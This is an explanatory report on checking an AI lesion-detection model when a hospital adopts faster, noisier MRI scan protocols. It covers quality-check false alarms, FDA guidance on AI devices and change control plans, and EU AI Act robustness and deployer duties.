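Even an accurate quality check produces many false alarms when poor scans are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are poor, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 7% of the good ones, which gives a Youden's index of 0.83. It flags 45 poor scans and about 67 good ones. Repeating every flagged scan would use up much of the time the faster protocol saves, so a person should look at each flagged image first.

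A check also detects whether a scan is degraded, not whether the model will fail on it. The hospital can use the paired scans to find the SNR where the model starts to miss lesions, and set the check's limit there. If the scanner uses deep-learning reconstruction, the check should measure noise in the raw data, since the finished image may look clean. The hospital can also track the average number of lesions the model finds per patient, and repeat the paired test if that number falls suddenly after a software update.

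### What US regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such models as medical devices. Its general guidance on AI-enabled devices, released in January 2025, is still a draft. It recommends what a manufacturer should include in a marketing application and how it should design, develop, deploy and maintain the device, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In October 2026 the FDA listed finishing this guidance among its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

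The FDA published its final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Such a plan describes how the manufacturer will modify the model and assess each change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with a plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The maker of the lesion model could, in principle, use a plan to retrain it for faster scans, stating in advance the noise levels, the test scans and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. The plan would not apply if the hospital sped up its scanner and the model stayed the same, because it covers only changes to the model.

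Neither document sets noise levels, voxel sizes or acceleration factors at which every model must be tested, although the FDA can ask for such evidence when it reviews a particular device. Guidance is also not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for medical devices do not apply until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many diagnostic models, to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the manufacturer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system should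 be resilient to errors and faults.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require tests across scan settings. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, interprets it in *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* as including robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions", which would plausibly cover noisy scans. The law does not define what level of robustness is "appropriate", though detailed standards could. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal shortcomings in the article in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

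The rules may also change again before 2028. The European Commission proposed moving the AI Act's requirements for medical devices into device law, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The July 2026 amendment left them in the Act, so they still apply directly, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, points out. But the reform of device law continues. The European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

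### Who answers for a new protocol?

Under the AI Act, the manufacturer (the "provider") is responsible for the model's performance under the conditions in its instructions. The hospital (the "deployer") must follow those instructions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that a deployer who controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hospital must also monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer. A hospital that chooses its own scan protocol controls the input data, so it would be mainly responsible for checking a faster protocol.

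The FDA's two documents are addressed to manufacturers and do not give hospitals a similar duty. But if a hospital scans outside the conditions in the device's labelling, the manufacturer's evidence no longer covers that use. In both places, the hospital should ask the manufacturer in writing, before starting the paired test, whether the new protocol falls within the instructions.

For a model already on the market before August 2028, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the manufacturer and the hospital only if the model's design changes significantly after that date. A hospital could therefore run an unchanged older model on much noisier scans without triggering these duties, while a manufacturer that retrained the model to handle the noise might trigger them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way, which may matter for public hospitals.
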